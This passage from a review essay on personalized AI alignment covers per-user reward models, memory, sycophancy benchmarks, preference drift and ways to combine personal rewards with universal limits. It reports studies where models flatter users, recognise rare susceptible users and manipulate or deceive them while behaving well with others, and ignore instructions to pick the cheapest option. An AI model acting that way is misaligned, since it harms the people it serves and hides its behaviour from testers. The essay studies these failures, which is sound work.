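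Dash and colleagues studied what ChatGPT's memory feature had stored. They obtained the ChatGPT records of 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it for research. The records of 65 of them contained 2,050 memory entries in total.

The users had explicitly asked for only 4% of the entries, and ChatGPT had created the other 96% on its own initiative. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". Their examples are all English, while 60% of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so the search may have missed some requests. It would have to miss a great many, though, to change the finding that ChatGPT created most entries unasked.

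GPT-4o found personal data, as European law defines it, in 28% of the entries, and especially sensitive data, most often about health, in 7%. OpenAI's policy is not to store sensitive information unless the user asks. The 28% and 7% figures are approximate, because GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample of 100. GPT-4o also found at least one mental state, such as a belief, an emotion or an intention, in 52% of the entries. These psychological labels were more reliable, with 93% agreement.

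In October 2026, many people shared a claim that ChatGPT was secretly writing a psychological profile of every user. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) points out that the study covers stored entries from a small group and doesn't show that users lacked control over them.

The most common mental states were desires, a category that includes preferences and goals. They appeared in 73% of the psychological entries, or about 38% of all entries, so most of what ChatGPT stored was not about what the user wanted. A fact such as a person's occupation can still help with an answer, but the policy has to infer how it should affect the answer.

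Most memory entries were faithful to what users had written. A language model classified 77% as stating or paraphrasing something in the user's history and another 14% as following logically from it. It classified 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported, though some of these may have come from uploaded files that weren't included in its input. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." The guess is plausible, but the user might have been choosing music for a friend. One such request would only slightly change a per-user reward model's estimate. The memory entry records the guess as a fact, without showing how strong the preference is or how uncertain the guess was.

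## What goes wrong when a system optimizes for one person's approval

Mistakes about a user's preferences do more harm when a system optimizes hard for the preferences it has inferred, because the answers with the highest scores are often the ones the reward model overrates. Even if the system predicts approval perfectly, optimizing for it can still harm the user, since people sometimes approve of answers that serve them badly.

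### Over-optimization with ten or twenty choices

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured over-optimization for ordinary reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). A large reward model played the part of the human judges, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. As the researchers optimized a policy against a smaller model, that model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the large model's score followed

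true reward = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the original model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. True reward peaks when d is a/(2b), and optimizing further makes the answers worse. Reward models trained on more data were generally more robust to optimization, and those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted choices little better than chance.

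A per-user reward model can be fitted with only ten or twenty of a user's choices because it reuses features learned from other users, but with so few choices, luck plays a large part in what it learns about that user. Suppose one feature is flattery, and a user who doesn't care about flattery sees five pairs of answers that differ only in that feature. Choosing at random, this user has a 19% chance of picking the flattering answer at least four times. If they pick it exactly four times, PReF's fitting procedure with ρ at 1 gives flattery a weight of 0.68. With β at 0.1 and an original model that gives both answers equal probability, the optimized policy then flatters this user 99.9% of the time.

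If a thousand such users each make five choices, they pick the flattering answer 50% of the time, give or take 0.7 percentage points. An error of 0.7 points shifts the pooled reward gap by about 0.03, which would make the same policy flatter people 57% of the time.

A per-user model can also fail when the user's choices contain no noise. Suppose a user's ideal answer is 200 words long and their reward is −((length − 200)/100)². They have compared 100 words with 150 and 150 with 200, and picked the longer answer both times. A model with a single positive weight on length fits both choices. As the policy writes longer answers, the user's true reward rises from −1 at 100 words to 0 at 200, then falls to −1 at 300 and −9 at 500, while the model's score keeps rising. A pooled model is less prone to this error because some of its raters will have seen 500-word answers and rejected them.

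Per-user models have some protection too. PReF's penalty keeps the weight on an untested feature near zero, and a vector of eight weights can be wrong along only eight dimensions, far fewer than an adapter with 4.2 million parameters.

The tests of PReF, LoRe and P-GenRM described above don't measure how a user's satisfaction changes as optimization gets stronger. The nearest result is from Ma and colleagues. Some of their policies got worse when trained without a penalty for drifting, but their reward models had no information about the user. The question would be easy to test directly with simulated users, because the researcher knows their true rewards. The researcher could fit user vectors to 5, 10 and 20 choices, optimize a policy at several values of β, and see where true reward peaks.

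### Why approval favors agreement

Flattery is a realistic example because some people do reward it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this tendency in three public datasets of human choices. They count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification, so agreeing with a true statement doesn't count. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer went along with it. The table gives the share of pairs in which people chose the more validating answer, minus the share in which they chose the less validating one.

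| Kind of claim | Anthropic's dataset | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for validation is harmless, because valid claims deserve it. The worrying figure is 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own questions. In the other two datasets, paid annotators made the choices. A per-user reward model would usually learn from people in the same position as the Arena visitors, judging advice about their own lives. The datasets also differ in their questions and the models that wrote the answers, so we can't be sure that personal involvement explains the gap.

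An average preference near zero can hide groups of people who want opposite things. Suppose that, when they are wrong, 30% of people pick the validating answer 80% of the time and the other 70% pick it 37% of the time. The validating answer wins half of all comparisons, so a pooled reward model learns no preference for or against it, while a per-user model learns to favor it for the 30%. The figures from Bhattacharjee and colleagues are averages over people, so they don't show whether such a split exists.

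User ratings have already contributed to sycophancy in a deployed assistant. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

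OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, although some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. The reward came from pooled ratings, so the episode is evidence about approval as a training signal but provides little evidence about per-user rewards specifically.

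Instructions to an automated judge can also introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong about the facts. For each of 20 values, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on criteria that emphasized the value, and again on criteria that emphasized its opposite.

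After 1,000 training steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the values emphasized, 36.9% with their opposites and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The rate was higher with the value emphasized than with its opposite for all 20 values, and the gap grew throughout training. Still, emphasizing a value added only two percentage points over a neutral judge, and the researchers had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to cause trouble. For 20 values picked at random, the rate was sometimes higher with the value emphasized and sometimes higher with its opposite.

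### What a profile adds

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of real conversation histories. For two weeks, 38 American college students sent their ordinary questions to a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini. They averaged 90 questions each, and the average conversation was about 34,000 tokens long. The researchers also used a model to condense each history into a memory profile.

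They then took ten posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They rewrote the posts as questions that any student might ask. Five models answered with no history, with a student's conversations, or with the student's memory profile. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong.

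| Model | Sycophantic with no history | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to criticize the user in 30% of cases without a profile and in roughly three-quarters with one. The result for GPT-5.1 suggests that this increase is avoidable, although that model already failed in 41% of cases without any history.

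The profile's contents may not have caused the increase in sycophancy. The prompt with the profile also included an instruction to personalize the answer, and models that understood a student's personality better were not significantly more sycophantic. Unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks raised the rate by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The 75-word limit on answers may also have left too little room for criticism. To separate the effects of the profile and the instruction, Jain and colleagues would need to test each without the other.

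The results differed for political explanations. Each student rated how closely answers on ten topics, such as immigration and taxes, matched their own views. On average, giving the model a student's conversations made no significant difference to these ratings. But when the model had inferred the student's politics very accurately, its answers were rated about a quarter to half a point closer to those views on a four-point scale. This effect depended on information about the user, as a per-user reward model's would.

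Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a more controlled test with 14 models and 3,298 messages written to elicit agreement, each matched to one of 953 synthetic users. Placing that user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points, while another user's profile made little difference. All 14 models agreed inappropriately more often, with increases from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A long technical conversation lowered the rate by 1.5 points, but a long personal conversation raised it by about two, even when it came from a different user.

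The difference between matching and mismatched profiles is good evidence that models tailor their agreement to the person. The size of the effect in everyday use is harder to judge, because the profiles were clean summaries of invented people and the messages were designed to elicit agreement. Putting 32,000 tokens of technical conversation between the profile and the message reduced the total increase to 2.4 points. Both studies also put profiles in the prompts of already trained models rather than training a policy on a per-user reward. Such training could make the effect larger by rewarding agreement with users who like it.

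### Personal details where they don't belong

A system can overuse what it knows about someone without flattering them. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) calls this over-personalization and tests for three forms of it. An assistant may mention personal facts that have nothing to do with the question, agree with the user's false beliefs, or answer different questions in nearly the same way because it keeps returning to the same facts. The benchmark has 1,700 test items for 20 users, whose histories come from an existing set of long conversations. For example, a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP and HTTPS differ, and a good answer leaves cooking out.

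The researchers tested six models with no memory and with four memory systems. Adding memory lowered the overall score by 26% to 61%. These are some of the results for GPT-4o-mini, where 100 is the best possible score:

| Memory system | Unrelated questions | False factual claims | Variety of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 81.0 | 71.9 |
| Simple retrieval | 77.6 | 38.6 | 63.3 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 44.4 | 56.0 |
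| MemU | 38.0 | 37.8 | 54.0 |

The first column of scores makes the problem look worse than it is, because a model with no memory can hardly mention personal facts and so gets a near-perfect score by default. The scores for false claims are better evidence, because a false claim is false whatever the assistant remembers about the person making it. Resistance to false claims fell by about half with every memory system in the table.

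Hu and colleagues traced part of the problem to retrieval. The memory systems returned stored facts even when none was relevant, and the models then gave each memory token more than twice as much attention as each question token. Telling the model to check whether a memory was relevant helped, as did compressing the memories. But the methods that raised *OP-Bench* scores most, by up to 20%, also lowered scores on a test of how well the model remembered the user by up to 8.5%. Methods that preserved memory improved *OP-Bench* scores by at most 6.7%. Language models wrote all the test items, which are single English questions. A language model graded the answers for irrelevance and for giving in to the user, and a measure of text similarity scored their variety. Real users might therefore find some of these answers less annoying than the scores suggest.

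A stored preference can also lead an assistant to make a decision that belongs to the user. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) used 20 questions whose best answer depends on the user's priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. With neutral memories, models almost always explained the trade-off. With a relevant preference added to memory, DeepSeek's model named an option without explaining the trade-off in 95% of answers, Gemini in 80% and GLM in 38%. A stored preference for short answers had the same effect in 38% of Gemini's answers and 33% of DeepSeek's, although a user who asks for brevity probably isn't asking the assistant to decide for them.

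Personalization can cost users money. Mireshghallah (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, gave 13 AI agents access to users' emails and profiles and had them choose flights, health insurance and graduate programs. In 325,000 experiments, eight agents systematically chose more expensive options for wealthier users than for less wealthy users who made identical requests. This could be reasonable personalization, since wealthier people may care less about price, but some agents kept doing it even when told to find the cheapest option.

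Hiding financial details from the agents removed most of the difference, but hiding other details left it unchanged or made it worse, by up to 40% for insurance, because the agents inferred wealth from what remained. Larger and more capable models did no better, and Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest effect.

### Preferences that have changed

A correct profile can become wrong when the user's preferences change. Suppose a user picks the concise answer in 20 similar pairs, then changes jobs and starts wanting detail. If the system gives every choice equal weight, its estimate keeps favoring concise answers until the user has made 20 choices for detail. If it instead reduces the weight of all earlier choices by 10% each time a new one arrives, the estimate favors detail after six new choices. But the system then never has the equivalent of more than ten choices to learn from, even for a user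 whose tastes are stable.

Often the user has already mentioned the event that changed their mind, so a system could adapt before seeing any new choices. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do this. In one example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct advice, but never states the new preference. When the user next asks for advice, one of five possible answers suits the new preference and another suits the old one.

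To make the changes realistic, the researchers surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants named an event they had planned, such as a new experience, and rated six preferences it might affect, both before and after the event. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of this movement may be ordinary inconsistency, which also appears when people judge the same pair of answers twice. The researchers did not observe the participants using an assistant.

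The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right. If mistakes were random, a quarter of the wrong answers would match the old preference. The share was higher for all 25 models, and significantly higher for 23. In tests on two of the newest models, supplying only the relevant conversations didn't help, but adding one sentence stating the change in preference raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points. So the models could use the new preference when told it, but had failed to infer it.

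The benchmark's design makes the models look worse than they might in practice. Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models all got wrong without the history. A model that falls back on its usual guess will therefore tend to be wrong, which may be why ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. And since most events in the survey did not change people's preferences in this way, sticking with the old preference after a single event is often sensible. A good assistant might ask the new chief executive how they want their advice, but a multiple-choice question doesn't allow that.

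Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened Since* (2026), a post on a blog written by an AI system, describes a study with a much wider gap. According to the post, nine models followed implied changes of preference in 2.2% to 13.3% of cases, while people did so in 93.3%. Presenting the test as an ordinary conversation raised the models' accuracy by 52 points, but they then overrode preferences that users had stated explicitly. These figures are second-hand, so they deserve less weight than those from *HorizonBench*. If the human score holds up, it would mean that the events contain enough information to infer the new preference.

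### When the system changes the user

A system can keep its predictions accurate by following a user's changing tastes, or by influencing the user to fit its predictions. Most methods assume that a person's reward function stays fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which the reward function can change over time and the system's actions can affect how it changes. The designer must then decide which version of the user's reward function to judge the result by.

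Suppose a user gets 5 units of value a month from long articles and 3 from clips that provoke outrage. After two months of clips, their tastes shift, and they now get 9 from clips and 1 from articles. A system could show them either articles or clips all year.

| Who scores the year | Articles all year | Clips all year |
|---|---|---|
| The user as they were in January | 60 | 36 |
| The user as they are each month | 60 | 96 |
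| The user as they are in December | 60 | 108 |

A system that collects ratings as it goes uses the middle row, so changing the user earns it more reward. It can do this without any explicit aim to manipulate, because clips produce more reward over the year. But it will favor clips only if it plans far enough ahead. Over two months, articles produce more reward than clips, 10 to 6. Over three months the totals are equal, and after that clips produce more. Carroll and colleagues accordingly find that a shorter planning horizon can reduce unwanted influence, but only partly.

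Scoring everything by this person's January preferences would protect them, but it would also penalize changes they might welcome. Someone who finds opera dull in January may be grateful in December that a friend kept taking them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining the right objective and find that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models with rewards from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to get good ratings by manipulating or deceiving users, for instance by encouraging a harmful habit that the user wanted to continue.

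In some experiments, only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation. The model learned to recognize them from what they said about themselves and manipulated them, while behaving properly with everyone else. This is hard to catch by sampling, because a tester who reads 20 random conversations has a 67% chance of seeing no susceptible user. Mixing in safety training, or using another model to filter out bad answers during training, helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes leading to subtler manipulation.

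Language models played the users, and the researchers decided what the susceptible ones would reward, so the experiment doesn't measure how common susceptible people are. It does show that a policy trained on approval can learn to identify them from the conversation alone, even when they are rare. A per-user reward model would make this easier because it records what each user approves of.

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 266 people either read a statement by a language model or debate a controversial topic with a standard or personalized chatbot. The participants' opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's stance moved substantially toward theirs. Personalization enlarged both shifts. Sycophancy was therefore a bigger effect than persuasion in a short debate, but small shifts could add up over months of use.

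Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model that longer period mathematically. The user's values, V, are a point in space, and so is the assistant's estimate of them, M. A third point, E, stands for the values that would suit current circumstances. At each step the assistant updates its estimate:

new M = M + λ × (V − M)

The user learns from experience, but the assistant pulls them toward its estimate:

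new V = V + w × (E − V) + α × (M − V)

Here λ is the assistant's learning rate, w is the user's, and α is the strength of the assistant's influence. The full model also includes random changes and the influence of other people. Without those, if E moves at a steady speed v, the user eventually trails behind it by

lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

With v at 0.01, w at 0.1 and no assistant, the lag is 0.1. Adding an assistant with an influence of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.05 increases the lag to 0.5, because the assistant keeps showing the user an old version of themselves. Raising the assistant's learning rate to 0.2 reduces the lag to 0.2. An outdated profile therefore influences the user as well as producing bad answers.

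Tomašev and colleagues call the extreme case value lock-in. They also assume that people use an assistant more when its picture of their values is accurate. The user's values and the assistant's picture of them can then stay close, and each can keep relying on the other's judgment, while both fit the world less and less well. The model assumes that assistants pull people toward their past values, so it isn't evidence that they do. It also assumes that one set of values suits a given time and place best, which many people would dispute.

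### Preferences about being challenged

Defenders of personalization can reply that many people want honest criticism. A per-user reward model should be able to learn this preference like any other, and would then reward answers that correct the user. On this view, a sycophantic assistant has failed to personalize.

Some evidence supports the reply. *The State of HUMAINE*, a summary of more than 100,000 human comparisons by the research recruitment company Prolific, finds that people reward substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1. In Community Alignment, when users made unsupported claims about themselves, annotators chose the less validating answer 7.7 points more often. Models also respond to signs that a user welcomes disagreement. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, models without a profile agreed inappropriately an average of 14% of the time with users who seemed open to disagreement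 and 34% of the time with those who didn't.

People may also dislike their own habits once they see them. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied how people leave personal judgments to language models, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship. They built a tool that analyzed 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people. Participants were often unaware of how much they relied on models for these judgments, and expressed dissatisfaction when the tool showed them.

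The same finding complicates the reply, because if people don't notice that they are handing over a judgment, their choices at that moment won't show that they would rather think it through. A reward model fitted to those choices would learn to supply more verdicts. Cheng and colleagues learned about the dissatisfaction by showing people a summary of their behavior, which is a different kind of evidence from a preference pair.

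People may also approve of answers that harm them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2026) reports experiments in which participants talked with language models about personal conflicts. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated these answers higher in quality. The 23-point preference for validation among Chatbot Arena visitors who made invalid moral claims is consistent with these results.

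Even a clear wish for criticism would be hard to learn from a short record of choices. It shows up only in pairs of answers where the user is wrong and only one answer corrects the mistake. If one pair in ten is like this, a record of 20 choices contains about two. The wish may also depend on the subject, since someone can want a harsh review of a business plan but gentleness about a divorce.

The reply works best for people who state a wish to be challenged in advance, and whose system gives that statement more weight than their subsequent ratings. The designer must then decide which of the user's judgments should count, and the ratings can't settle that. It would help to know how often the judgments conflict. An experiment could give people advice that either validates or challenges them, collect one rating immediately and another a month later, and train a separate reward model on each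 set of ratings. If people do want to be challenged, they should favor criticism more often in the later ratings, and the two reward models would produce noticeably different assistants.

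## Limits that hold for every user

Some users would still choose false reassurance after a month's reflection, and some want help injuring someone else. In these cases, predicting the user's wishes more accurately makes the assistant worse. Developers therefore combine the user's reward with rules that apply to everyone. How they combine the two determines whether a strong enough preference can override the rules.

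### Adding a personal score or testing the answer first

In the first design, the system adds a shared score to a personal one:

total reward = r_shared + α × r_user

The shared score is the same for everyone, and α controls how much the user's own preferences count. In the second design, the system rejects answers that fail a fixed test and picks the one with the highest r_user from the rest.

Suppose a user with high blood pressure feels fine and asks whether they can stop taking their pills. This user dislikes bad news.

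| Answer | r_shared | r_user | Total, α = 1 | Total, α = 3 | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blunt no, with reasons | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| A gentle no, with reasons | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| "Yes, you can stop" | −3 | 4 | 1 | 9 | No |

The first design picks the gentle answer when α is 1, but the false answer scores higher than the gentle one once α exceeds 2. The second design picks the gentle answer no matter how large the personal score is.

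Even with α at 1, the first design doesn't rule out the false answer. If the original model assigns all three answers equal probability and β is 1, the optimized policy gives the false answer 3.5% of the time when α is 1 and 95% of the time when α is 3.

Keeping α small does not reliably protect users, because r_user can grow. PReF's weights get larger as a user repeats the same choice, which has the same effect as raising α. A developer can prevent this by capping r_user. If r_user always lies between 0 and 4 and α is 1, no preference can make up for a shared penalty larger than 4.

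Siththaranjan and colleagues saw a safety standard weaken in a similar way when they trained one reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness judgments.

Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, favor the second design, in which universal values set ethical boundaries and the system optimizes personal preferences within them. But they also describe weighting the universal values based on ethical principles, which sounds more like the first design. A weight guarantees a boundary only if something limits the personal score.

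The second design depends heavily on the test, which can pass bad answers or reject good ones. Optimizing r_user makes the first error more likely to matter. Suppose the test wrongly passes 2% of falsely reassuring answers, and the system draws 100 answers, of which 50 are falsely reassuring. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 50 passes is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. The system then picks a falsely reassuring answer, because this user likes those best. Ranking the surviving answers by the total reward instead of r_user alone would help, since a falsely reassuring answer would still have a low shared score.

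The test may also reject a good answer. Suppose it blocks every answer that states the maximum dose of a strong painkiller, and a hospice nurse needs that number. The answer has a shared score of −3 and is worth 10 to the nurse, while advice to ask a pharmacist has a shared score of 3 and is worth 0 to the nurse. With α at 1, the first design gives the nurse the number, because that answer totals 7 and the advice totals 3. The second design always withholds the number, however much the nurse needs it. If one user in a thousand is a hospice nurse, this mistake hardly changes average satisfaction, so a developer who looks only at averages won't notice it.

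### Harms that build up over many answers

A test that examines one answer at a time can't catch every harm. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, list nine benefits and eleven risks of personalized models, and several of the risks come from long use. They set benefits beside risks because the two are often closely connected. These are the ones for individuals:

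| Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|
| Efficiency: fewer prompts to get a result | Effort: users do unpaid work by giving feedback |
| Usefulness: answers that meet the user's needs | Dependency: over-reliance and excessive use |
| Respect for the user's values | Reinforcement of the user's biases |
| Autonomy: more control over the model | Profiling: putting people in categories without their consent |
| Empathy and companionship | Treating the model as human, and unhealthy attachment |
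| | Loss of privacy |

Personalization could benefit society by better serving people whose dialects or disabilities current models handle badly. It could also increase polarization, and access would be unequal if only some people could afford a personalized model.

How a system learns about its users affects which risks are most serious. Kirk and colleagues expect more profiling and invasion of privacy when a system infers traits from behavior, and more reinforcement of existing biases when it relies on ratings. They also note that minorities may have to do the most work, because the default model suits them least.

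Testing answers one at a time isn't enough to catch polarization. Suppose a user asks a hundred political questions, and every answer is accurate but emphasizes the facts that favor the user's side. Each answer could pass an accuracy test, yet the user would end up with a one-sided picture. Gârbacea suggests maximizing the user's satisfaction subject to a minimum diversity of viewpoints. The developer could require, for example, that at least 20 of the 100 answers include the best argument for the other side. This applies the second design to a series of answers, so the system has to keep track of its earlier answers.

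*Personalisation within bounds*, a 2023 preprint by Kirk and colleagues, proposes a risk-based framework with three tiers for limiting personalization. National and international bodies set the outer limits, organizations can add their own, and users personalize the model within both.

### Three classes of behavior and a case that resists them

Gârbacea gives a more specific account of what users should be able to change:

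| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Open to personalization | Style, tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| Needs safeguards | Value-laden topics, sensitive content, vulnerable people, emotionally charged situations |
| The same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, harm to third parties |

The safeguards for the middle category are transparency, user control and limits on reinforcing harmful patterns. In general, users may choose model behavior that mainly affects themselves, while behavior that affects others stays the same for everyone.

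Many value-laden questions fit this scheme well. Guan and colleagues use the question of what happens after death as an example. Their answer for a nonreligious person describes the end of brain activity, while their answer for a Christian begins with what Scripture teaches. The answers differ in emphasis, but the accuracy of a report of Christian teaching does not depend on who reads it.

A preference for reassurance about a health risk is harder to place. Suppose a user's test results mean a 15% chance of a heart attack within ten years, and medication would lower it to 10%. The user's past choices show a liking for comforting answers. The assistant could comfort them in several ways:

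- It could explain that 85 of 100 people with these results won't have a heart attack in that time, and that medication would improve the odds. This is a matter of tone, since "15 of 100 will" states the same fact.
- It could give the figure of 85 and leave out the medication. Everything in the answer is true, but the user may miss a treatment they would have wanted.
- It could tell them there is nothing to worry about, which is false.

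The second answer fits all three classes. Gârbacea lets users personalize emphasis, and omission is an extreme form of emphasis. The situation is emotionally charged, and the missing information is critical to the user's safety. This answer would pass a test that checks only whether each sentence is true.

Gârbacea's general principle doesn't settle the matter either, because the person most at risk is the user. If people may decide about effects on themselves, this user should get the comforting answer, but Gârbacea's third class keeps facts and safety information the same whatever the user prefers. A good reason to follow the third class here is that people who choose a reassuring answer usually take it as evidence that they are safe, so their choice doesn't show that they would accept it if they knew what it left out.

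A user may still make an informed decision not to hear about a risk. An assistant can respect that decision without lying by leaving out the figures and saying that it did so at the user's request. The user must have asked for the omission; it isn't enough for the system to infer that they would like it.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic draw the line

OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explained which rules a user can change and how. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the company's October rewrite of the Model Spec. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

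| Level | Examples | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | No contribution to catastrophic risks, direct physical harm or lawbreaking | Nothing a user or developer writes |
| User | Truthfulness, objectivity | An explicit instruction |
| Guideline | Tone, style | An explicit instruction or an implicit cue |

OpenAI requires explicit instructions at the middle level because a change in the model's factual stance should be visible to the user. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one based on a prediction of what they want to hear.

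A per-user reward model learns from a user's choices, which are not explicit instructions. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a learned taste for reassurance could therefore soften the tone of the heart-attack answer but could not leave out the medication. OpenAI is more permissive about stated wishes than Gârbacea, who requires factual accuracy for every user, even one who asks for something else.

The October version also has a new section on memories and other context. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should not treat a one-time request as a lasting preference, and an inferred preference never outranks an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. The model should also consider who will read the answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has told the model she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it drafts a message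 to her colleagues.

Anthropic's comparable document, *Claude's Constitution*, describes the values and behavior the company intends for its model Claude. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that it plays a crucial role in training. It contains a few "hard constraints" on high-stakes behavior, such as never giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). For most other behavior, Anthropic relies on the model's judgment.

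Anthropic explains this choice with much the same trade-off as in the painkiller example. Fixed rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. Mowshowitz sees a wider difference in approach, with OpenAI relying on principles and rules of action and Anthropic emphasizing character. Both companies keep the list of absolute limits short, which blocks fewer good answers but leaves more to the model's judgment of each user and situation.

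### Auditing millions of different assistants

A common objection to personalization is that it undermines shared standards. If every user gets a model that behaves differently, regulators can't audit every model, users can't expect equal treatment, and companies are hard to hold responsible. Gârbacea replies that personalization and shared standards are compatible, because a system can adapt its style and emphasis while keeping the same standards of accuracy and safety. She adds that pooled models already behave inconsistently.

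A single written standard doesn't guarantee uniform behavior. When OpenAI tested its models against its own Model Spec, overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These rates cover everything in the Spec, including tone, so they don't measure how often the models broke a hard rule.

Whether her first point holds depends on how developers enforce the limits. In the first design, the personal score can outweigh the shared one for some users and not others, so an auditor has to sample users. If the auditor tests the assistants of 1,000 random users and finds no violations, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of assistants would fail the same test. With ten million users, up to 30,000 assistants could still fail, and the failures may be concentrated among the most vulnerable people.

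In the second design, the auditor can examine the fixed test. If its result depends only on the prompt and the answer, one audit covers every user. But some limits have to depend on the user. OpenAI, for example, has extra safeguards for people under 18, so an auditor would need to check one version for adults and another for minors, which is still far easier than checking millions of versions.

An audit of the fixed test wouldn't detect unequal treatment among the answers that pass. To detect it, an auditor can send identical requests with different profiles, as Mireshghallah did with AI agents. The objection that personalization makes auditing harder and more expensive is therefore right, but auditing remains possible if companies give outsiders enough access to run these tests. To investigate an individual complaint, an auditor would also need the profile the system used at the time, so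 companies would have to keep old profiles, which would somewhat reduce users' privacy.

### Accuracy, refusals and trust

The results from *OP-Bench* and from Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that today's personalization weakens accuracy. But the systems they tested put memories or profiles in the prompt and didn't test the answer separately, so the results don't show how well the second design would protect accuracy.

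Accuracy and refusals need separate tests, because a model could start agreeing more with users' opinions while still refusing dangerous requests. The method Bhattacharjee and colleagues used to test agreement would also work for refusals. A researcher could send the same harmful requests with no profile, with the user's own profile and with a stranger's, and count the refusals. Some profiles should include a claim that would justify the request, such as working in a hospice. If refusals fell only for those profiles, the model might be using context sensibly, but anyone could make the same claim to get around the limit.

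Users' ratings are unlikely to reveal a loss of accuracy. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people discuss a controversial topic, such as the value of space exploration, with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. They randomly assigned the model to argue for or against a position and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert.

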